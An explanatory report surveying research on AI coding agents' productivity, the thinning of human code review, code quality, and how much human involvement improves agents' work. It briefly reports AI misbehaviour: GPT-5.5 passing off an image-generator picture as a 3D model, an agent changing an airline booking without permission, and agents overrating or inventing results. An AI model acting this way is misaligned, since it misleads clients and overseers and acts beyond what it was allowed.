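METR has other doubts about the numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Its own staff, who know the earlier results well, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the change.

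### More merged pull requests

Researchers can also avoid relying on memory by counting what developers finish. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago did this by comparing 24 organisations that used Cursor with eight similar ones that didn't, before and after Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code. The eight served as the comparison group, as Australia did in the Change.org study.

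Organisations with Cursor's agent merged 39% more pull requests, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise significantly. However, the comparison group had only eight organisations, so one unusual company could shift the result. Cursor's president welcomed the findings but cautioned that no single metric captures AI's economic effect on software engineering.

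*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, July 2026), a larger study, reported a smaller figure. It examined the spread of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run from a text terminal, among engineers at Microsoft. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and therefore sells Copilot CLI.

They studied active engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January 2026. They modelled how many pull requests these adopters would otherwise have merged, using the records of colleagues who never used either tool. Over the next four months or so, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. These engineers already had other versions of Copilot, including an agent inside their code editor, so the 24% measures the gain from adding a newer kind of agent. That may be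 much less than the gain over having no AI at all.

These engineers chose whether to use the tools, so early adopters may have been more ambitious than their colleagues or had a busy spring ahead of them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested for this by running their model as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and they found no effect. This suggests that the two groups weren't already diverging, but it can't rule out some other change in January that affected only the adopters.

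The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Using agents more didn't necessarily cause the increase, because a week full of coding gives an engineer more reasons to open the agent and also more pull requests to merge. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the pattern as an association.

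The same caution applies to their comparison of products. The gain was 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code, but engineers weren't randomly assigned to a tool, and the researchers can't explain the difference.

The overall gain lasted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be due to chance. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects had found a gain that disappeared by the third month.

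Merged pull requests are still an imperfect measure of output. A developer can raise the count by splitting work into smaller pieces, a problem that task-level randomisation prevents. Demirer and colleagues also found much smaller gains in releases than in coding activity.

The evidence on who benefits most is mixed. In Sarkar's data, developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate, according to the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership (*What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*). Experienced developers were also more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and those who did accepted more of the result. With autocomplete, less experienced developers had accepted more of the suggestions.

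At Microsoft, however, junior engineers gained more than mid-level engineers. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because developers can accept an agent's code more often without getting more done. General experience also differs from deep knowledge of one codebase, which was associated with a larger slowdown in METR's first trial.

### What each kind of study can establish

Researchers don't agree on what to measure. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, including completion time, lines of code, merged pull requests, bug counts, satisfaction and stress. A typical paper used about five.

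Even "completion time" can mean a measured time, a percentage someone estimated afterwards, or a score on an agreement scale. Some questions give developers no clear way to report a negative effect. For example, a developer who disagrees that AI improved their productivity might mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse.

Results based on people's perceptions were positive more often than results from objective measures (71% against 55%) and negative less often (7% against 14%). Wittig and colleagues regard this comparison as exploratory, partly because some papers contributed several results. It also compares different studies of different people. METR knows of only one study that collected both kinds of evidence from the same developers on the same outcome. In that study, METR's own first trial, the developers' perceptions were wrong about the direction of the effect.

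Each design has a blind spot that more data of the same kind won't fix:

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of developers' own tasks (METR's trials) | Whether AI changes the time for work that people will do either way | Gains on work they refuse to do by hand |
| Random assignment of tasks set by researchers | The effect of AI on identical work | Whether people get more done in their actual jobs |
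| Comparing adopters with others over time (Sarkar; Murphy-Hill and colleagues) | Whether output rises in real workplaces, and for how long | Whether adopters differ in some other way, or what the extra output is worth |
| Time estimates by language models (METR; Epoch AI) | A rough ceiling on time saved | Whether anyone would have done the work without AI |
| Surveys (METR) | How much people believe they gain, across many kinds of work | Whether they are right |

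METR is considering several changes to its trials, but most would fix one weakness and introduce another. It could assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect. METR could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from choosing them but remove much of the realism that made the first trial valuable. Short, intensive experiments at higher pay look more promising, since people may tolerate a few days without AI more easily than months of switching back and forth.

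Better trials of this kind would still compare having AI with not having it, as most field experiments do, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). A company whose developers already use agents every day would benefit more from a comparison of two agents, or of two ways of working with the same agent.

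## How much of the added code reaches users, and who checks it?

A merged pull request reaches users only in a release, which they still have to install and find useful. Most of the gain in coding seems to be lost over these steps. One company doubled its pull requests, but people checked a shrinking share of them.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues traced this loss across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot. In a matched event study, they paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who never did but had been about as active, and compared how the output of the two changed over the next 30 weeks.

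People often try a new tool in a busy week, so the comparison developer had to have opened a pull request on the matching day exactly one year earlier. The comparison uses the earlier year because someone who seems to work without AI in 2025 may be using it undetected, which was less of a problem before agents spread.

In the last ten of those weeks, developers who had adopted autocomplete made 36% more commits than expected. The gain from synchronous agents was 109%, and asynchronous agents added commits of their own worth another 34%. Developers tend to keep their older tools, so Demirer and colleagues add the effects together and report rounded cumulative gains of 40%, 140% and 180%. The gains are much smaller closer to the user:

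| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents (their own work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Autocomplete and synchronous agents together show a gain of about 140% in commits but only about 30% in releases. The paper's summary gives that 30% alongside the full 180% gain in commits, which includes asynchronous agents. The 30% excludes them because they can't publish releases themselves.

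The figures are averages of each developer's own percentage change, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time programmer. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although together they made only 11% more commits. With synchronous agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

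Some of the gain may also come from enthusiasm for trying a new tool. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and found 23% more commits half a year later. That is much smaller than the 109% gain, and some of it may be a real productivity improvement from Docker.

The release figures are less reliable than the rest. They cover only the minority of developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. Of the three products with separate estimates, only Claude Code shows a clear gain (29%), while the estimates for Copilot's synchronous agent and Codex are close to zero. Counting releases can also understate progress, since a release with twice as many fixes still counts as one.

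### More apps, but no more use

The number of new apps in app stores is one indication of how much of the added code reaches users. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google Play, new apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

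More new apps came out, but their total use didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat in Apple's and Google's stores and kept falling in Chrome's. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be worse than the earlier ones, or users may not find them among so many, and the store data can't show which. It is also early to judge, because agents only became common in 2025 and a good app can take years to attract users. App stores also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, where the extra code could have benefits that nobody has measured.

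### Why twice the code isn't twice the software

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production function, a formula that relates a process's inputs to its output. They treat software development as a chain of stages from lines of code to releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as reviewing a pull request or deciding what belongs in a release.

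The benefit of extra code depends on how well it can substitute for that effort, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. A bicycle factory with twice as many frames but no extra wheels, for example, makes no extra bicycles. When it is above one, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for software, which makes it fairly similar to the bicycle factory.

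A simplified version has one stage and gives equal weight to code and human effort. If *x* is the amount of AI-assisted code and human effort stays fixed at 1, then:

output = (0.5*x*⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. When *x* is 1, output is 1. If AI doubles the code, *x*⁻³ falls to 0.125, the sum in the brackets falls to 0.5625, and output rises to 1.21, a gain of 21%. If the amount of code grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output approaches only 1.26, so the first doubling delivers most of the possible gain from more code.

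This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.25, unlimited code would raise output by 100% instead of 26%, and at 1 or above there would be no ceiling.

Demirer and colleagues' own version gives the previous stage's output a weight of about 0.75 and repeats the calculation at every stage. They fitted it to autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. Starting from the 228% rise in lines of code, their rounded values give these results:

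| Autocomplete's effect on | Model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The match is good, but a model with two adjustable numbers should come close to five values that mostly decline. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and don't claim to have found the true production function.

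With the same values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, roughly the gain autocomplete already brought. Synchronous agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, agents must be helping with more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from files, commits and pull requests, which rose far more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code.

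The ceiling also assumes that human effort at the later stages stays the same. But developers who write less code can spend more time reviewing code, or a company can give the reviewing to AI as well.

### The company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the result using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

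The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. Little changed when the email went out. Output rose as individual developers started using the tools and kept rising as they used them more.

AI may not explain the whole increase, because other things also changed at the company over those months. To account for this, he and colleagues use difference-in-differences, as in the Change.org study. If a developer opens 50% more pull requests after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose AI use didn't change open 20% more over the same months, they divide 1.5 by 1.2 and attribute only the resulting 25% gain to AI.

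This method works if the developer would have kept pace with those colleagues without AI. Developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted it, which somewhat supports this assumption. But if developers also decided to work differently in the month they adopted AI, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of that decision.

The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46. About 12% is a jump when the developer starts using AI, and the rest grows with the amount of AI-written code the developer has accumulated. The second part is weaker evidence that AI caused the increase, because a developer who gets more done for any reason will also accumulate more AI-written code.

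Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't adopted AI yet, give average adoption effects of 14% and 18%. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These figures aren't comparable to the 1.46, which includes the growth from accumulated use. The basic method gives 42% for the same average effect, or 22% after adjusting for company-wide changes in each month.

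He and colleagues think the stricter methods underestimate AI's effect because they treat the company's steep rise in early 2026 as a background trend. That trend probably does contain some of AI's effect, since 36 of the 113 developers who counted as never using AI had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. Even so, the estimates differ so much that it is much safer to say AI raised output than to say it caused most of the doubling.

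Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects.

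### Who reviewed the extra code?

The company as a whole opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the company turned to automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
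| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests also roughly tripled. Before the target, about 11 of every 100 pull requests went without human review. For every 100 pull requests it had then, the company later had about 310, and roughly 99 of those went without human review, about nine times as many as before.

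The number of silent approvals, in which a reviewer clicks "approve" without writing anything, roughly tripled, while their share of all pull requests stayed near half. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before. Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, but with more changes to review, they probably didn't read each one as closely as before.

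Review also became slower where people still did it properly. After the target was set, pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision than similar ones by the same developer. Total waiting times rose in 2025 and then fell, but mostly because fewer changes went through a full review. Among merged changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise in volume.

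In terms of Demirer and colleagues' model, the company raised the ceiling by replacing some human review effort with AI. This is a real gain if the AI reviewers catch the errors that people would have caught. They didn't directly test whether that happens, and human reviewers also miss plenty of errors.

### Reverts stayed flat, but bug fixes may not

The best sign that quality held up is that reverts didn't become more common. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and individual developers' shares didn't rise after they adopted AI. If the thinner review had let through many changes that obviously broke the product, those shares would probably have risen.

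They are much less informative about ordinary bugs. Teams revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and they often write a fix instead. The total number of reverts can also rise while their share stays constant. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer. Bug-fix pull requests grew faster than either, to 2.6 times their earlier number. Some of these may have fixed old bugs that nobody previously had time for, and others may have repaired new AI-written code, but the company's data doesn't distinguish between them.

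He and colleagues checked whether developers had to repair their own AI-made changes soon after merging them. Within a week, developers followed AI-labelled changes with a bug fix of their own 5.3 percentage points more often than they did other changes. But they also followed them with new features 4.8 points more often, so the developers making AI-labelled changes seem to have been busier in general. The check would miss any bug that a colleague fixed or that surfaced a month later.

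In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They checked whether a later commit had changed or removed each line, and sorted those commits by purpose.

Overall, later commits changed lines written by agents about as often as lines written by people. But commits that corrected something changed agents' lines at a 46% to 49% higher rate than people's, depending on the statistical model. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. People made more than half of the fixes to agents' code. Per line of source code, security scanners flagged problems at a 14% higher rate in agents' code than in people's, and serious problems at a 51% higher rate, although scanners raise false alarms.

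The real difference could be larger, because some of the "human" code was probably written with AI that left no trace. Even so, the measured difference is 1.3 lines in a hundred, which many teams would accept for a large gain in speed.

Xia and Miller found no significant difference in reverts, but their estimate was very imprecise, so the company's reverts could well have stayed flat even if the rate of bugs rose.

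They also found that projects which merged more pull requests without review reworked agents' code more, relative to people's code. Each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed pull requests was associated with about 6% more rework. This is the most direct evidence here that skipping review causes problems later, but it is weak. The result was barely statistically significant, the measure of rework includes every later change and not just repairs, and the six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

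### Code that is harder to change

Code that works can still make later changes harder. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Among the adopters, warnings from static analysis, which scans code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by about 41%. Both increases lasted, although the gain in speed had disappeared by the third month.

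Much of this came from having more code. After allowing for project size, the researchers found no significant effect on warnings, but Cursor still made the code about 9% more complex. More complex code slowed later work, but complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel out Cursor's benefit. The researchers therefore suspect that many developers also got frustrated and stopped using it.

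Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and models and how people use them have changed a great deal since. At the company with the doubling target, the gain grew over time instead of fading. Better models, pressure to meet the target, or the unlimited budget could explain that.

There may also be a cheap way to limit the damage. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, asked whether it matters if a project keeps written instructions for its agents alongside the code. These are files of the kind Anthropic recommends for lasting rules, with coding standards or an order to run certain checks before finishing. The researchers looked at open-source projects whose first observed AI coding tool was an agent:

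| Change after adopting an agent | Without instruction files | With instruction files |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |

This evidence doesn't establish that a few pages of instructions halve the problem. Fewer than 4% of the projects with such files had added them before the month they adopted an agent, so the files may be a sign of a careful team more than a cause of better code. Projects with files were also already more popular. Judging by the standard errors, the gap in complexity could easily be due to chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call the findings hypothesis-generating. The files take so little effort to write that a team might as well have them, but they don't replace review.

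### From code to profit

The study doesn't show whether the extra pull requests raised profit, because He and colleagues have no data on what those pull requests earned or what later repairs will cost. The company with the doubling target spent $856 per active developer on Claude Code in April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. That is roughly $19 per pull request, which is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

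Most companies can't yet point to a financial result from AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), a survey report by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, found that the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The figure covers every use of AI, so a software company can't use it to judge whether its coding agents are paying for themselves.

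## When does a person's involvement improve an agent's work?

A person improves an agent's work mainly by supplying something the agent lacks, such as a fact, a preference or the authority to approve an action. Other involvement often adds little and sometimes spoils work the agent would have got right. There is less evidence for this than there is on speed, because few researchers have varied how much a person takes part while keeping the task the same.

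### What agents finish alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an agent can complete a freelance project with no help. Its 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers, include floor plans, product designs, animated videos and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The agent receives the client's brief and files and returns finished work. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with what the professional delivered. A project counts as automated if most of them judge that the agent's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

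| Date | Best agent | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first two figures come from the index's creators, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The third comes from the model's maker, Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). In Anthropic's results, the next best models, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

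The rise came from a better test setup as well as better models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and, for Fable 5, a budget of $150. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The Center found that this helped, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Part of the improvement therefore came from having an AI do the reviewing that a person would usually do.

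AI reviewers still can't replace the human judges. The Center's automated judge accepted 17.9% of the work by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, while people accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it used an image generator instead, and the result would have impressed anyone who looked only at the picture.

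The index also tests agents under conditions that are unusually good in one respect, because Mazeika and colleagues made sure the brief and files contained everything needed to do the job and left out projects that require talking to the client. An agent given two vague sentences would probably succeed less often. But the index gives no credit for work that one round of client comments could fix, so it doesn't measure how much a person's involvement would help.

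Success also depends on whose standard the agent has to meet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### How much time does delegation save?

An agent can save a lot of time without matching a professional. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared two products from the AI company Perplexity: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out tasks. They estimate that Computer cut the time for a task by 87%, from 269 minutes to 36, and the cost by 94%. Perplexity supplied the data. The lead author, Jeremy Yang, is on the company's technical staff, according to a Stanford Digital Economy Lab talk announcement (2026).

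The researchers compared 10,000 cases in which the same user had sent almost the same opening message to both products. They estimated how long people would take instead of measuring it. Jeremy Yang's newsletter post about the study explains that they listed the actions Computer took, set aside those that Search could also do, and judged how long an experienced person would need for the rest. For tasks done with Computer, the 36-minute total combines the 26 minutes that Computer worked on average with the 10 minutes they assumed a person spends giving instructions and checking the result.

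The 269-minute estimate therefore depends on the assumption that, without the agent, a person would have done by hand everything the agent did. Many people would have taken a shortcut or settled for less. METR's Cadillac tasks have the same problem, because the time saved is time that nobody would have spent. The researchers' two other estimates don't solve it. One came from a language model and gave similar results, and the other came from interviews with 25 users, who reported working 5 to 300 times faster.

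The time advantage would disappear only if the estimates of human time were about seven times too high, or if a person spent about four hours on oversight. Yang advises reading the figures as orders of magnitude. It is quite safe to conclude that these early users saved time on tasks of this kind, but not that they saved 87%.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Users seemed dissatisfied 55% less often with Computer than with Search, but the researchers inferred this from the tone of each user's next message, and a user who hasn't noticed a mistake will sound satisfied. Computer also paused to ask the user something in 38% of sessions, so users were still involved in many of these tasks. The researchers assumed the 10 minutes of oversight instead of measuring it, so the study can't show whether that oversight improved the work.

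An earlier comparison, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), suggests that quality suffers when people are left out. It found that agents worked 88% to 97% faster than people and cost 90% to 96% less, but did worse work and sometimes made things up. Workers who fitted AI into their usual way of working became only 24% more efficient. The paper recommends dividing a task by step, so that agents do what is easy to program and people do what agents do badly. The agents it tested are more than a year old, so the steps that agents do badly have probably changed.

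### Testing the same task with more or less human help

A better test would give the same agent the same task and change only the person's role. Shao and colleagues moved towards this in 2024 with Collaborative Gym, a test environment in which a person and an agent can both act without taking turns. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting researchers adjust how much and in what way a person participates.

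In HAS-Bench, a language model, GPT-4.1, simulates the customer or colleague, with instructions on what that person knows and wants. The 397 tasks cover customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies, as well as coding, research planning and bargaining.

HAS-Bench has five levels of human agency, meaning how much say the person has. The numbering runs in the opposite direction from the scale by Feng and colleagues, so a higher level means more human involvement:

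| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| A1: Full automation | Nothing; the agent can't contact anyone |
| A2: Minimal human input | Answers or approves at a few key points |
| A3: Equal partnership | Answers questions, comments on drafts and approves actions, mostly when the agent asks |
| A4: Agent-assisted | Does the same, and also steps in unasked |
| A5: Human-driven | Leads throughout, with the agent as a helper |

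Wu and colleagues tested A1, A3 and A4. In one airline task, a customer asked for the cheapest flight the day after the original booking. The agent working alone kept the customer in business class and changed the booking without permission. At A3, it asked which cabin the customer wanted, learned that economy was fine, and got approval before making the change.

Across five models, moving from A1 to A3 raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1, which also served as one of the agents, gained 16.9 points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, gained nothing because it could not act on the help.

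Some of the gain comes from the test's design. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated people information the agent needed, so an agent that couldn't ask was bound to fail more often. Coding and research are fairer tests because the agent gets the specification or research goal at the start. GPT-4.1 still improved on these, from 39% to 52% in coding and from 13% to 67% in research.

The gain doesn't depend on GPT-4.1 playing the person. On a sample of 60 tasks, the GPT-4.1 agent succeeded 15% of the time alone and between 27% and 40% of the time with help, depending on which of four language models played the person. But human reviewers checked whether the scenarios were realistic, not whether the models behaved like real people, who get tired, misread questions and give wrong answers. The agents are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help or use it better.

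### Why more help rescued 27 tasks and broke 13

Wu and colleagues then compared A3 with A4, using GPT-4.1 on the 145 coding and research tasks. In this comparison, A4 meant that the simulated person sent one message containing relevant information at a fixed point in each task, whether or not the agent had asked for it.

With the extra message, the average success rate rose from 52% to 64% in coding and from 67% to 70% in research. The agent solved 27 tasks that it had failed at A3, but failed 13 that it had solved at A3. In coding, it newly solved 19 tasks and newly failed 6, compared with 8 and 7 in research.

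A language model classified the 13 failures. In seven, mostly in research, the message came too early. In the other six, mostly in coding, it was redundant or distracting. Each task was run only once, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

None of the 13 failures came from misleading advice, but the researchers had prepared the message in advance with relevant information, so it was unlikely to be wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often real people would mislead an agent. The experiment shows that even correct information can do harm, but it didn't measure how often a wrong correction would. The message also arrived on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the agent was doing, while a person who was watching might choose a better moment.

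Unrequested help also seems likely to become less useful as agents improve, because they leave fewer failures to fix and more successes to spoil. At A3, GPT-4.1 solved 80 of the 145 tasks and failed 65. With the extra message, it solved 42% of the tasks it had failed and failed 16% of the tasks it had solved. If the message had the same effect on a better agent that solved 72 tasks out of 100, it would fix about 12 of the 28 failures and spoil about 12 of the 72 successes, for no net gain. Above that success rate, the message would do more harm than good. The actual break-even rate could differ, since better agents may also be harder to distract.

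An older meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled the results of many earlier studies and found a similar pattern. According to *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), it showed that collaboration tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and often worsened results when the AI was better.

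One likely reason is that people who are worse than the AI at a task can't reliably tell which of its answers need correcting. This is a good argument against asking people to correct an agent's work in a field they don't know, but a much weaker argument against asking them what they want. For example, a customer who knows nothing about airline booking systems may still be the only one who knows which cabin they would accept.

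### Which kind of help suits which problem?

HAS-Bench also separates three kinds of help: clarification, in which the person supplies missing information; feedback, in which the person comments on a draft; and control, in which the person approves, blocks or takes over an action. Wu and colleagues allowed GPT-4.1 only one kind at a time, then all three. The table gives the share of tasks it solved out of those it had failed alone:

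| Problem | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person has facts the agent lacks | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| The person has requirements they haven't stated | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Several people's wishes must fit together | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| The work needs repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| The goal changes partway through | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |

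Clarification helped most when something was missing at the start, and feedback helped most when the agent needed a reaction to a draft. Having all three kinds of involvement available was best only when the goal changed. The groups are small (only 18 tasks in the benchmark have a changing goal), so a gap of a few points means little. But the results don't support the idea that more ways to intervene are always better.

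Wu and colleagues found that, when an action needed permission, the agent avoided acting without it 100% of the time with control alone, compared with 51% with clarification alone and 54% with feedback alone. The difference is partly true by definition, because without the control channel the agent could not get valid approval and could stay safe only by not acting. The result is still a useful reminder that answering an agent's questions does not authorise its next action.

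For the web shop's discount bug, this suggests that the developer should say at the start whether customers may combine two different codes, because that rule isn't in the code for the agent to find. The developer should also keep the power to approve anything that touches live orders. Comments on the fix can wait until there is a draft. Messages in between are most likely to help if they contain new information, such as a change of plan by the shop's owner.

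The person's behavior also affects the agent's success. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated person three personalities in each field. In coding, these were a novice who says little, a senior reviewer who gives detailed comments and a very impatient programmer. The agent's success rate differed between the best and worst personalities by 22 points in coding and 63 points in bargaining. The person's share of the steps barely changed, so the difference came from what they contributed rather than how often.

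### Letting the agent decide when to ask

If badly timed help does harm, the agent could lead and call on the person only when it needs something. Tang and colleagues tested this on real people with their system, Human Tool, which treats the person as one of the agent's tools. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their abilities, their knowledge and the decisions they wanted to keep. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, then broke the task into steps and asked the participant for ideas, preferences or permission when it judged that they had more to offer.

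The study had only 32 participants, of whom 16 planned trips within a budget and 16 outlined stories. Each did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and waited for the participant to lead.

| Result | Participant leads | Agent leads |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plan accuracy | 73% | 87% |
| Story quality, scored by a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
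| Story win rate, judged by 20 people | 37% | 61% |
| Mental effort on the story | 87.9 | 70.6 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Mental effort also fell in travel planning, but not significantly. Participants said they had more managing to do with the ordinary assistant, such as rewriting prompts and checking answers.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from asking the person at the right moment. Human Tool also guided participants step by step, encouraged them and challenged their ideas, and some credited the guidance for their better results. A tutoring system that never handed control to the AI might have done as well. No agent worked alone in the experiment, so it compares two ways of sharing work and can't show that the person improved on what the agent would have produced unaided. Ju and Aral's advertising experiment had the opposite gap, because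 no person in it worked alone.

An agent that leads also has to recognise when it needs help, and some agents fail to do so. In HAS-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 could consult the simulated person on all 30 research tasks at A3, but it made less use of that person than any other model did in any field. It submitted a finished proposal 87% of the time but solved none of the tasks.

The opposite risk is that the person stops directing the agent. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants felt "carried along" by the agent's strong guidance, and the researchers suggest adding light checkpoints where people can take back control. Each checkpoint would also be another interruption, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether the added control is worth it. They didn't measure completion time, so their experiment can't show how much time a person saves by letting the agent lead.

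## How much freedom do people give agents in practice?

Most of the time, a coding agent runs for less than a minute before it stops. Heavy users let it act without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still supervising it. They probably are, but more by judging plans and results than by watching the agent work.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. One of its two sources is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions and see how long the agent ran and when the user stepped in. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software work.

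The other source is Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers in many fields. With this data, it can judge each action in context but can't follow an agent through a whole task. The sample also overrepresents agents that make many calls, such as coding agents, relative to their share of deployments.

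Run times come from Claude Code's logs, but Claude classified details such as task complexity, the reason for an interruption and whether a person was involved. Anthropic checked some of these classifications against internal data, though it could not read customers' conversations because of privacy rules.

Anthropic also sells both products, and its conclusion that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action suits its business. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most data on real use, and that these labs often analyze it to answer their own questions.

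### How long agents run

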